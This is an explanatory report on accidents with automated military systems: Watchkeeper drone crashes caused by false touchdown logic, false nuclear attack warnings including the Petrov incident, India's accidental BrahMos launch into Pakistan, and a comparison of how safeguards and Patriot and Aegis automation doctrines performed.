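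*a* − *q* > 7

for a tenth of a second. The formula subtracts one kind of quantity from another, so it is a rule of thumb with no direct physical meaning, and a fast enough drop of the nose can satisfy it without any jolt. If the nose is falling at 12 degrees a second, *q* is −12. Even if *a* is −4, the opposite of a landing jolt, the result is 8 and the computer registers a touchdown. The rule is reasonably safe as long as the window opens only when the drone is about to land.

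### The crashes of 2014 and 2015

Watchkeeper crews can turn off the automatic aborts. Most overrides cancel one reason for aborting, but "master override" cancels all of them and leaves only the crew's own abort button. It is meant for landing the drone when another circuit would endanger people more than a poor landing would. As a side effect, if the laser altimeters fail or disagree on the final approach while master override is on, the computer stops using them and opens the ground-touch window at 20 metres to allow for errors in the GPS height.

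On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew took a Watchkeeper on a training flight from West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* summarises the findings of the official inquiry, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016). Thunderstorms were forecast, so the crew decided to end the flight after 90 minutes. They worried that the laser altimeters would give poor readings over a wet runway and cause an abort, so they switched off the abort triggered by altimeter differences and then selected master override.

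The drone was still 10 to 15 feet (about 3 to 4.5 metres) up when the computer registered shaking from turbulence as a touchdown. The tail surfaces pushed the nose down, and the drone hit the runway. The Defence Safety Authority confirms that the window for detecting touchdown had opened at 20 metres. At the normal setting of one metre, it should still have been closed. The crew's screen showed that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a radio call on the control tower's frequency.

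Britain's military aviation regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying the Watchkeeper the next month. On 2 November another of the drones crashed while landing at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. This time the computer registered a landing when the drone was still 325 feet up.

The airfield was in fog, with a cloud base below 100 feet. As a drone joined its final approach, the computer switched on the laser altimeters to test them. The drone was at about 110 metres, and the manufacturer gave the altimeters' effective range as 50 metres, so they could hardly have measured its true height. The lasers reflected off the cloud just beneath the drone and gave readings of less than a metre, which were low enough to open the ground-touch window.

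On the first approach, the computer did not register a touchdown and aborted the landing when time ran out. On the second, it registered a touchdown and a bounce, then aborted the landing. The crew then selected master override and tried again.

| Time | True height | Events on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46 | 362 ft | The altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the ground-touch window opens |
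| 15:49:49 | 325 ft | After a false touchdown, a false bounce and a cancelled abort, the status changes to "on ground" |
| 15:50:25 | 136 ft | The altimeters disagree with each other and with the GPS height; master override prevents an abort |
| 15:50:46 | 23 ft | The drone reaches the point where it should level off; the tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 15:50:48 | 0 ft | It hits the runway at an angle of 35 degrees |

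A routine manoeuvre caused the false touchdown. The drone was slightly too high as it joined the approach, so it lowered its nose to reach the correct path, and the nose dropped fast enough to satisfy the formula. The drone then flew normally for almost a minute with the wrong status, because the computer did not act on the status until the part of the landing that used it. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) gives the impression that the final dive began at 325 feet, but according to the recorded data it began at 23 feet.

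The inquiry named three causes: the cloud, the use of the laser altimeters at that height, and "flawed VMSC software logic" (VMSC is the drone's main computer). The drone also measured its height by barometer and GPS. Either measurement would have exposed the false laser readings, but the computer did not check the lasers against them when it opened the window.

People had disabled two protections. Before the first approach, the crew followed their reference cards and selected an override that prevents false ground-proximity alarms in cloud. A known defect had swapped this override with another, so it was labelled "altitude deviation". The same bad readings that opened the window would have triggered the suppressed alarm. Although the alarm would have been false, it would have aborted the landing. The master override then removed the time limit that had prevented a crash on the first two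 approaches.

The crew had no obvious need to land when they did. The drone had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had used less than five hours' worth. The captain reported feeling pressure to land before the end of the crew's duty period, though several hours of it remained. Their landing slot ended at 4 p.m. and it would soon be dark, but no other aircraft was due and the airfield would probably have given them more time. They did not call the weather office to ask whether the fog might clear. They considered landing in low cloud safe and normal because they had a published procedure for it.

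On the second and third approaches, the crew's screen briefly displayed "Air Jump", the computer's term for a bounce. A bounce can only follow a touchdown, so the message meant that the computer had registered a landing while the aircraft was still hundreds of feet up. A crew would have needed to know the landing logic well to work this out. Even the inquiry panel had to read the detailed specification, under the supervision of the companies involved.

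Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reported that the head of the Defence Safety Authority thought people should stop calling the Watchkeeper an all-weather system. The inquiry recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing while the aircraft was still flying.

### The missed landing of 2018

On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper at West Wales Airport had the opposite problem when its computer failed to register that it had landed. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the drone touched down beyond the planned point. As it neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and the drone powered up its engine and took off again. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided across a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond where it should have landed. UAS Vision's *Report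 Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* adds that it came down less than a mile from a school holding a sports day.

The ministry's report concluded that pressing the engine cut "was the cause of the accident". It judged that the drone would otherwise have completed its circuit, after which the crew could have commanded another approach. (Forces News writes that this would have happened if the crew had "taken control", but that contradicts the finding. The drone needed them to leave the engine running.)

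The conclusion is fair but incomplete, because it focuses heavily on the pilot's final action. The drone had landed, and the pilot saw it suddenly take off again. Two Watchkeepers, one of them at the same airport, had already crashed after the computer registered a landing that had not happened, so the pilot had some reason to distrust the computer. Two more had crashed in 2017 after taking off from that airport. Janes reported that a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised Thales and the ministry over the 2017 crashes for not fully understanding how the drone works and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

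## False attack warnings and an accidental missile launch

The Watchkeeper's landing computer moved the drone's controls in response to its own false reading. Computers that warn of nuclear attack, by contrast, do not launch weapons, so an error in one can start a war only if people act on it. Such computers gave false warnings of attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983. In March 2022, however, India accidentally fired a real missile into Pakistan.

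### Who has to confirm an alarm

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites scanned for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. If a launch was real, ground radars should detect the missile itself minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, something that caused a false detection in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

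Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, the Pentagon's command center, and a reserve center in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so if NORAD sent a false message, their own sensor displays would show nothing.

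An alarm could go through three levels of telephone conference. At the first, the missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts conferred until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and could order steps to protect American forces. Only the third level, the missile attack conference, included the president, and none had been called by October 1980. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 display conferences on harmless events and 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the second level.

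One of those four, in March 1980, involved real missiles. The Soviet Union launched them from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). A second kind of sensor would not have resolved that alarm, because the missiles were real and the doubt was about where they were going.

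A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. The radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified records of the false alarms. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile off the Oregon coast. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call about the warning. In a note quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

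### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning displays showed a simulated mass Soviet attack as if it were real, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that a test scenario had got into the computers handling live warnings. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was running as part of a test and passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

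The scenario was designed to be realistic, so little on the screen showed that the attack was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the scenario had the signature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify it as false. But within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles. According to Brown's report, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes from the appearance of the data to NORAD's assessment. Either delay would have used up most or all of the warning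 time in a real submarine attack.

By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear force had raised its alert level. He concluded that "the systems worked as designed" and prohibited staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million.

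Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, found the reply insulting and was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts. Whatever his motives for writing, Brezhnev had reason to worry, because Soviet officers who detected American aircraft taking off could have raised their own alert, which the Americans would then have detected. Some people now fear this kind of loop between automated forces. When journalists later asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

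### The failing chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled the message began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

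The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve center's showed 9,000. Nobody took any action beyond a technical investigation. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) pieces together what happened six days later from official accounts that do not always agree. The times are those in Washington:

| Time | Events on 3 June 1980 |
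|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; around this time crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
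| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; a display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

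In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, they could tell because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. Yet the incident lasted half an hour and reached the second level of conference. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer called that conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and thinks officers gave more weight to their checklists than to the sensor data. Contrary to its supposed purpose, the conference prompted the launch of the Pacific aircraft.

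The false alarm may also have come closer to the president than the conferences suggest. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recalls in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him about being woken at three in the morning by a call from Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles. By this account, Odom called again to say there were 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, and Gates blamed an exercise tape, which supports that date. Podvig connects them with 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, on either date officials were still passing the warning up by telephone even though duty officers had doubted it from the first minutes.

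NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system could produce false warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, says that software installed after 3 June to catch the error had failed to do so. NORAD dismissed the alarm within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 to end its alert. Brown wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", and he feared that people might ignore a real alarm after enough false ones.

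Officials and the press made much of the fact that the chip cost 46 cents. But NORAD could not get it to fail again in tests, and as Podvig observes, stray 2s do not explain displays of six or 9,000 missiles. GAO put the blame on inadequate software checks of outgoing messages, which is more useful, because any chip may eventually fail. Several of the remedies dealt with that weakness:

- The line test no longer looked like an attack warning.
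- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to the other posts.
- Messages carried a check number, which the sender calculates from the contents and the receiver calculates again. If a digit changes on the way, the two results should differ.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

GAO found in 1985 that false reports were still occurring. In testimony to Congress that year, it said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents.

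### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled the launch of an American Minuteman missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Petrov's main reason for thinking the alarm was false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. Petrov had better grounds than most officers for distrusting the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning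 the warning system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

The probable cause was sunlight reflected off clouds. In an article reproduced on armscontrol.ru, Geoffrey Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol suggest that there were scattered high clouds above the missile fields around Malmstrom, an air base in Montana. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent the infrared sensors a flash as bright as a rocket's exhaust.

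The missiles would have needed up to half an hour to arrive, and Petrov said later that he was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and no further step towards a response is known. Petrov telephoned to insist that the alert, which was already on its way, was wrong. The Arms Control Association writes that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, which is less accurate.

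It is doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a war. At least three higher command centres, ending with the General Staff, still had to assess the warning. Soviet forces were also organised to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a General Staff that believed the alarm would probably have prepared them to fire and then waited. But Petrov could not know what his superiors would do. Chatham House describes the incident as one of the low points of the Cold War, when senior officers might have been readier to believe the worst.

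### The missile India fired into Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, from near Ambala in northern India. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that it landed near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that it damaged a wall in a residential area and hurt nobody. The missile was unarmed, but Pakistani officers watching it could not be sure of that. At the 3,200 kilometres an hour The Tribune gives, it would have covered the 124 kilometres in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Daily Times notes that a BrahMos fired from northern India could reach Pakistan's capital, Islamabad.

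Two days after the launch, India attributed it to "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. On 23 August the air force announced that a court of inquiry had instead concluded that three officers caused the launch by departing from standard operating procedures (Kadidal, 2022). The government dismissed all three, a group captain and two wing commanders.

The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'* asks whether the two explanations are connected, and cites sources who said the missile went off during an inspection of the unit's readiness. Both could be partly true, for example if the officers skipped a step that would have made a fault harmless. The August statement did not describe what they had done. The head of the company that makes the missile, quoted by Business Today (2022), compared their conduct to "riding a bicycle without hands" and said there had been no technical fault on the company's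 side. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and even if he was right, his account leaves open why a few omissions during an inspection were enough to launch a missile. The air force changed all its missile-handling procedures in April, four months before it announced the finding.

Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires to protest and demanded a joint inquiry, but India carried out its own. Pakistan therefore had to rely on India's word that the launch was an accident, even though India had taken two days to explain it and later changed the explanation.

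On either account, the launch was uncommanded because nobody meant to fire, but only the first account attributes it to a machine fault. No check caught the error in time. The damage stayed small because the missile carried no warhead and happened to hit a wall, and because Pakistan protested instead of firing back.

### How much a near miss proves

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that the machines had produced false information but people had evaluated it correctly, and that senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before a bomber with its engines running could attack. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* relies on their findings to answer critics who want to retire America's land-based missiles. The record supports the senators on the facts, since none of the American alarms led to a missile attack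 conference and no bomber took off.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that this is very reassuring. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when nobody expected a war. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly.

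A false alarm may be much more likely to get past checks if it coincides with a crisis. Suppose, using invented rates, that an alarm must pass three independent checks and that each misses one false alarm in ten. One false alarm in 1,000 will get through. If a crisis makes everyone more inclined to believe the alarm, so that each check misses one in three, one in 27 will get through. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, but a single crisis is too little evidence to estimate the real rates.

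The fact that no false alarm has started a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such wars occur at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3 ÷ *T*. The National Security Archive's earliest example of a false alarm dates from October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. At the usual 95 per cent level, the 66 years since then without such a war rule out only rates above 3 ÷ 66, or about one war every 22 years. The record is also compatible with one war in 10,000 years. Counting the thousands of display conferences as successes does not tighten the limit, because it depends on how many years have passed.

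Those conferences also do not prove that the officers could tell a false alarm from a real one. None of the 3,850 concerned an attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time. This relates to Brown's worry about people ignoring a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern when they asked whether the command posts could have coped if a real attack had followed a burst of stray data.

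The incidents are more informative about particular checks. In 1979 and 1980 the decisive check did not depend on the faulty computer, because satellites and radars sent their data to the command posts by separate routes. Officers still had to trust the sensors over the warning display, but they had good evidence within a minute or two. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and Petrov had to judge the warning before radar could help. An officer who knew less about the software might have confirmed the launch. The American checks are therefore better evidence of a sound design, although they would have been less effective against a radar fault like that of October 1979.

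Podvig concludes that keeping a person in the decision guarantees little when the procedures assume that an attack could come at any moment. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that once American plans included launching missiles during an attack, they weakened the older safeguard of waiting for proof.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just after the alarm of 6 June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski to support forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack. A president could then respond at a time he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This remedy did not depend on knowing how likely a disaster was.

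## What the incidents share and what the record leaves out

The best-documented incidents run from a torpedo in 1944 to three fighters over Kuwait in 2026. Most became public because somebody died, a foreign government protested or an armed force lost an expensive aircraft. They are therefore not a random sample, and are better evidence of how such incidents occur than of how often they happen.

### The main incidents

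In the table, "no command" means the system acted without a command, "unintended result" means a command had a result that wasn't intended, and "wrong information" means a command was based on wrong information.

| Year | System | Kind | Immediate cause | Time to intervene | Deaths | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Torpedo, USS Tang | No command | Jammed rudder or faulty gyroscope | 20 seconds | 78 | Navy damage report |
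| 1979, 1980 | US missile-warning computers | Wrong information | Test data on live displays; a failing chip | Minutes | 0 | Defense Department; Senate; GAO |
| 1983 | Soviet warning satellite | Wrong information, but no order to attack | Probably sunlight reflected off clouds | Up to 30 minutes | 0 | Reconstruction by outside analysts |
| 1988 | Aegis, USS Vincennes | Wrong information | Misattributed IFF reply; false reports of a descent | 7 minutes | 290 | Command investigation |
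| 1989 | Phalanx, USS El Paso | Unintended result | Gun fired again at falling wreckage | Seconds | 1 | None published |
| 1991 | Phalanx, USS Jarrett | Unintended result | Gun locked on to chaff | Seconds | 0 | Navy statement |
| 1996 | Phalanx, Yugiri | Wrong information | Order to fire before anyone confirmed the aircraft's position | Almost none after the order | 0 | Japan's Defense Agency |
| March 1999 | Global Hawk | No command | Stray termination signal | None | 0 | Air Force accident board |
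| December 1999 | Global Hawk | Unintended result | Plan with a taxi speed of 155 knots | Not published | 0 | Air Force accident board |
| 2003 | Patriot, Tornado | Wrong information or unintended result | Jet classified as a missile; no IFF reply | Under 10 seconds, or about a minute | 2 | RAF board; US Central Command |
| 2003 | Patriot, F/A-18 | Wrong information or unintended result | False missile track | Seconds | 1 | US Central Command; Army |
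| 2007 | Oerlikon gun, Lohatla | No command | Broken connection in the turning gear | About 2 seconds at most | 9 | Military board; police |
| 2009 | Reaper, Afghanistan | No command | Loss of control, cause unpublished | Long enough to send a fighter | 0 | Air Force statement; leaked documents |
| 2010 | Fire Scout, Maryland | Unintended result | Timing error in lost-link software | 23 miles of flight | 0 | Navy |
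| 2015 | Watchkeeper, Boscombe Down | Unintended result | Computer registered a landing in mid-air | 1 minute | 0 | Service inquiry |
| 2020 | Tor-M1, Flight 752 | Wrong information | Launch vehicle misaligned with north | 45 seconds | 176 | Iranian civil inquiry; Canadian government team |
| 2022 | BrahMos, India | No command | Disputed: a fault, or officers who departed from procedure | None reported | 0 | Air force court of inquiry |
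| 2024 | Aegis, USS Gettysburg | Wrong information | Faulty IFF; jet mistaken for a cruise missile | Not published | 0 | Command investigation |
| 2026 | Kuwaiti forces, three F-15Es | Probably wrong information | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | Findings unpublished |

Two airliners account for 466 of the 557 deaths. In both cases, a person decided to fire based on wrong information. But an airliner carries far more people than a fighter, so the death toll is a poor guide to which kind of failure is most common. Luck and equipment also affect the toll. ABC News' *Two US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* reported that one of the two aviators shot down near the Gettysburg had minor injuries. Both aviators and the six shot down over Kuwait survived because they had ejection seats, which airliner passengers do not have.

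More time to intervene did not reliably prevent harm. Nobody could have stopped the gun at Lohatla once it began to turn, but the Vincennes crew had seven minutes, and the operator near Tehran fired his second missile 30 seconds after the first. In those two cases, people either had no reason to doubt what they believed or did not act on the reasons they had.

### Conditions nobody had planned for

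Many of these systems operated in conditions their designers had not planned for. Patriot's designers prepared for a mass attack, but in 2003 its crews were watching a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Watchkeeper's landing software did not account for laser reflections from cloud just below the drone. Phalanx could not distinguish a missile from the wreckage of a target it had already hit. Hawley called Patriot's logic "brittle", and the description also fits the other two systems.

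Such conditions were often known before the incident. Army tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks before the war. One Watchkeeper had crashed after a false landing a year before the next one did, and the Gettysburg's crew had put up with IFF faults for weeks. Somebody in the organisation knew about the weakness, but the people who could have dealt with it either did not hear of it or did not act.

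Thorough inquiries almost always found several causes. The RAF board named eight factors in the loss of the Tornado, and Iran's investigators named four errors. The Defense Science Board, as Kahn and colleagues note, explained the Patriot shootdowns with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes in all of them line up.

The safeguards partly produce this pattern. If they catch every failure that occurs alone, only combinations will cause accidents, so investigators will find combinations. The number of reported causes also depends on how much an inquiry publishes. The public account of Lohatla centres on one broken connection, but the accident might look less simple if South Africa released the full report.

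The holes are often not independent, though the cheese model can also give the impression that they are. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 occasions and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million occasions. If the failures all come from the same missing piece of equipment, the three fail together once in 100. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was closer to the second case, because without a data link it had neither the wider air picture nor a normal way to receive IFF codes.

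Missing information was a factor in most of the shootdowns, though in some cases someone had the information at the time. One battery did not have the information it needed. On the Vincennes, however, several consoles showed the correct altitude, and a lawyer on the staff of the Gettysburg's carrier group had noticed friendly symbols where the missile was supposed to be. Another sensor or data link would help when the information is unavailable, but when it is already there, the addition could make matters worse by giving a busy crew one more thing to check.

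### Safeguards that failed or came too late

The safeguards meant to stop or recover a machine have a poor record in these cases, partly because people study the cases where they fail. The lost-link procedures of the Fire Scout and probably of the Shadow did not run properly. Nobody had fitted batteries in the JLENS balloon's deflation device. The Watchkeeper's crew had switched off the abort function that had saved the drone on its first two approaches. The Gettysburg's order to cease fire came minutes after the second missile.

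People rarely use such safeguards, so a defect can stay hidden until an emergency. The safeguards may also need the same power supply, sensor or radio link that has just failed. The checks that stopped the American nuclear alarms worked better because they were used by officers every day and did not depend on the faulty computers.

A backup can prevent crashes even when engineers don't fully understand the fault. From 2013 the Reaper had a series of electrical failures that engineers traced to its starter-generator but could not fully explain. The emergency battery lasted about an hour, after which, an Air Force colonel said, "the airplane goes stupid and you lose it". HeraldNet's *More U.S. military drones crashing than ever as new problems emerge*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the Air Force began to install a second generator in July 2015 and had fitted it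 to 47 of the 60 affected aircraft by early 2016. The main generator had failed in flight 17 times on drones with the second generator, and each time the drone landed safely.

That is unusually good evidence about a safeguard, because it includes the times the safeguard worked. But a spare generator has a simple task, which is to supply electricity. A safeguard against wrong identification has to determine what the target really is, or help somebody do so.

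### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Two organisations can use similar automation in very different ways. Kahn and colleagues, in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared how the US Army runs Patriot with how the US Navy runs Aegis. An Aegis crew can activate "doctrines", which are sets of rules for what the computer may do by itself. They correspond closely to Patriot's modes:

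| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

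The services taught their crews different ways to use these options. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time for a decision. Critics said the Army trained its crews in rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned sailors that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

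Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour people's. Both approaches ended in deaths. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. If so, the habit of trusting the machine mattered more than the mode it was in, and forbidding automatic mode without changing training would have achieved little.

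The contrast is useful, but it simplifies the evidence. The manual used to teach sailors to doubt their IFF also included the rule that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A person following that rule exercises little more judgement than Patriot's software did when it treated the Tornado in much the same way.

The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. This overstates what the system could do, because people labelled the tracks.

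A month after the study came out, the Gettysburg fired on its own carrier's jets while its crew believed that a faulty IFF system was working. The crew trusted its equipment too much, although the Navy supposedly taught crews to be sceptical of it. Crews can apparently lose that habit, or never acquire it, whatever their service's doctrine.

Some of the difference between the two services may also come from their targets. A Patriot crew has less time to respond to a ballistic missile than to an approaching aircraft, and that alone would push an army towards automation. Two services and a handful of accidents are too few to separate the effect of culture from the effect of the target. The comparison does show that the machine's design left its owners a great deal of choice in how to use it.

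### Operator, machine or organisation

What an inquiry blamed depended partly on who conducted it. Armed forces examining their own accidents often blamed only an individual or a broken part. India dismissed three officers over the BrahMos launch, Japan blamed the Yugiri's gunnery officer and captain, and South Africa's board found a mechanical failure and no negligence. Outside investigators more often blamed the organisation. GAO was more concerned about NORAD's weak software checks than its failing chip, and RAND traced the Global Hawk's taxiing accident to a neglected planning system.

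The pattern is clearest in the loss of the Tornado. The RAF board mostly blamed American practice, while US Central Command blamed the British transponder.

There are exceptions. The British defence ministry's own safety authority blamed the software logic of a drone the ministry had bought, and the US Navy's investigators found failures at several levels above and around the Gettysburg's captain. Outsiders also tend towards certain findings. Auditors, for example, usually find bad management because their job is to look for it.

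Makers and users disagree in the same way about ordinary crashes. Frank Pace, an executive at General Atomics, which builds the Predator and the Reaper, blamed most Predator accidents on pilots' mistakes on landing, according to *War zones*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation. But after a 2007 crash in Iraq, an Air Force instructor told the accident board, "We know we are flying with some defective stuff, but we still do it."

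Both men may have been right, but neither mentioned the role of the Predator's buyer and maker. The aircraft had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, and losing any of them would bring it down. Pace explained that people had expected the enemy to shoot the drones down fairly soon, so they did not want to pay for backup systems. When an alternator fails, an investigator can accurately report a mechanical fault, but the buyer and maker had decided years earlier not to fit a second one.

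The diagnosis affects the remedy. After the Patriot shootdowns, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if crews could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Commanders can change such rules in a day, while better software may take years. Punishing an operator is also quick, but it does not change the display that the next operator has to use.

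### Why 418 crashes do not give a rate

The Washington Post also produced the largest public count of American drone accidents. Its reporters used more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records to identify 418 major crashes worldwide between September 2001 and the end of 2013. The military rated 194 of these as Class A, which meant that the accident destroyed the aircraft or, under the 2014 standards, did at least $2 million in damage. The other 224 were Class B, which started at $500,000 in damage.

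These classes are based on cost, and most of the crashes were not uncommanded behaviour in any useful sense. Mechanical breakdowns, bad weather and pilots' mistakes brought down most of the drones. When a propeller breaks, the drone falls without anyone ordering it to, but no sensor, program or control link contributed to the fall. In at least five cases pilots forgot to turn on the system that keeps the aircraft stable, or turned it off by accident. One pilot lost a Predator near Kandahar because she did not realise she was flying it upside down.

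White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a more recent and typical loss. A Reaper's engine failed in August 2025 near the end of a 19-hour mission. A damaged wire had probably shut down the fuel system. The crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart the engine and guided the drone for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing. The Air Force lost the $23 million aircraft, but the crew had control of it almost to the end.

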